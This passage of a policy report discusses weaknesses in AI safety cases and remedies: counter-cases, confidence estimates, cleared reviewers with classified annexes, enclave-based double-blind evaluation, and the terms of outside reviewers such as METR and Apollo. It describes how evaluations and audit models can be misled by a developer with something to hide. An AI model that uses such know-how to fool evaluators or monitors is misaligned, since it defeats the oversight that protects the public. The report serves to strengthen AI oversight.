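In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" that produced long, obscure documents at the expense of real safety. He criticised routine outsourcing, too little input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that examined only the process. His review proposed calling the documents "risk cases" so that writers would look for dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the idea and rejected it.

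### Weaknesses in AI safety cases, and three remedies

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from engineering but left out much of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of a design until the system goes out of service. AI researchers tend to write one at release, and to argue that a model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, with test flights forming only one part of the case.

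Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that rest directly on test results, without an argument connecting the two. One published framework uses test results this way to support the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks. Other researchers would write separate safety cases for different stages of a model's life, which could hide how a decision early in training affects a later safeguard. Feakins and colleagues add that if AI developers abandon the methods other industries used, they can't cite those industries' record as a reason to trust AI safety cases.

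This last point is convincing, but the older methods are not enough by themselves, because the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from the same engineering tradition. A safety case depends on whether someone honestly looks for danger. Starting early would still help with nuclear risks, because a developer that records which nuclear texts it removed before training, and why, has evidence that it could not easily reconstruct at release.

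Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks writing a safety case is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An author who has to defend a conclusion may well stop noticing facts against it. But without an argument, readers can't tell which uses the evidence covers, so it seems better to keep the argument and add people whose job is to attack it.

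One remedy is to have an outsider write the safety case. An outsider has less stake in the release but may not know how the system works, and Haddon-Cave counted routine outsourcing among the causes of paper safety. Barrett and colleagues want the developer to write it, under the organisation's name, because the developer takes responsibility for the release. A separate team can provide independence if it reports to the board or a regulator and has no stake in the product's success.

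That team should write a counter-case, the best argument that the release is not safe enough. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases, which challenge Google DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, on human oversight, and on testing the product without assessing the organisation around it. A counter-case for Tern might argue that its enrichment questions missed the steps where amateurs get stuck, that customers can combine tools in ways nobody tested, and that withdrawal would come after a user had already received the one useful answer. The developer would then have to answer each point or narrow its claim.

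The third remedy is for the developer to state its confidence in each important claim and identify the weakest one. Reviewers should estimate their own confidence before they read the developer's, so that its number doesn't anchor theirs. They can then focus on the claims where the estimates differ widely. Each figure needs a reason beside it, because a precise number can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

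### Checking secret evidence

For nuclear and military tests, the most practical reviewer is someone with a security clearance who did not run the test and does not work for the unit that wants the model. Governments have used cleared inspectors for decades, but the method is still new for AI, where US weapons specialists have tested Claude since 2024. It is limited by how few people understand both secret weapons work and how AI tests can mislead.

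The reviewer's findings can go into a classified annex, with a public summary like the statement suggested earlier for Tern's laboratory test. Legislatures already use this arrangement for intelligence matters. It seems largely untried for AI release assessments, though nothing technical prevents it. The laboratory could publish the annex's hash on the day it releases the model, so a cleared official could later confirm that nobody had changed the annex. A second cleared reviewer should compare the annex with the summary, because the public cannot read the annex.

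Technical methods could reduce how much developers and evaluators have to trust each other. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, with unreleased prompts.

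The test ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data so that neither the machine's owner nor its other users can read it. Google and the evaluator first approved the code. The hardware then produced a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code the enclave had loaded. The enclave received the weights and prompts in encrypted form and sent the result only to the party both sides had chosen. This kept the prompts hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

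The evaluators in the pilot could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. The model fitted on a single processor, while the largest models need many. According to the technical report, the computing overhead was below 5 per cent, and legal agreements and code review were the greater burden. Still, the pilot was a large advance on a 2024 demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute, which used the obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

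Enclaves are at the pilot stage. A weapons laboratory probably would not send its questions to a developer's cloud, however good the encryption, so the developer might have to put the model's weights on a government computer instead. Attestation also confirms only that particular code ran, so a cleared specialist would still have to judge whether the questions resembled real weapons work.

Other methods are less developed. An evaluator can publish questions with only the hashes of the correct answers, so that a developer can check its model's answers without receiving an answer key. This works when the answers are exact and hard to guess, but not when the questions themselves are secret. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, could in principle establish that a named model produced a given score. Producing one takes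 far more computing than running the model, so the technique is not yet practical for the largest models.

Some of these tools could also help reviewers check claims about missing evidence. In a demonstration by EleutherAI and OpenMined, outsiders queried a private training dataset without seeing all of it. The same method might let a reviewer check whether a developer had filtered out nuclear texts. *Auditor in a box* proposes that a language model inside a trusted computer repeatedly check a company's internal practices. The model could search records for unreported tests of nuclear-relevant uses and return only the relevant entries. This remains a proposal, and a developer with something to hide might learn how to mislead the model.

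### Who the reviewers are and who pays them

Outside reviewers gained much more access in late 2026, on terms that vary widely.

| Reviewer | Money and resources | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Anthropic's plan is for non-profits to use their own funds | Its findings, with narrow redactions and no company veto |
| Accenture, inside Anthropic | Anthropic pays it directly | No settled standard for reporting |
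| Apollo Research, inside OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing time | Two reports, subject to redactions and the rule on staff conversations |
| Transluce, inside OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing time | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| AVERI, on the Gemini pilot | It took no payment for the work | The method; its findings went to Google in confidence |
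| Government institutes | Taxpayers | It varies, and the US need not confirm that it reviewed a model |

Among outside reviewers, METR has the strongest terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October, with access close to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged communications with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

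Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is weaker. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor with such business could hurt its own sales by finding a serious problem at Anthropic, even if its audit fee is safe.

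OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six has four months and Transluce has six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He also says that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This matters for release assessments because a policy only protects people if the company follows it.

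OpenAI had dismissed three employees the month before for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, staff may now be more careful about what they tell reviewers, and on-site observation depends on staff speaking freely.

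Reviewers can be financially independent of developers on a small scale. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, has suggested funding many more audits through pooled industry money or a rule that companies pay for auditors but do not choose them. The second idea would remove much of the auditors' incentive to be lenient, provided that whoever chooses them is also independent.

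Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wants a network of private bodies to inspect developers and answer officials' questions about national security. His *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues that a single licensing agency could not cover such a wide range of risks and would be exposed to political pressure. Private reviewers can be more specialised, but each one with deep access is another target for spies. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held results from nuclear-relevant evaluations would need much stronger protection.

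Most of the new access for outside reviewers concerns how models behave. METR's published reviews up to November cover automated research, misalignment and internal monitoring, among other subjects, and none mentions nuclear or military uses in its title. OpenAI's first agreements focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. But searching Anthropic's records for nuclear-related evaluations, comparing them with its system cards and publishing a list of the differences would not require METR's staff inside the company to have a nuclear physicist's expertise.
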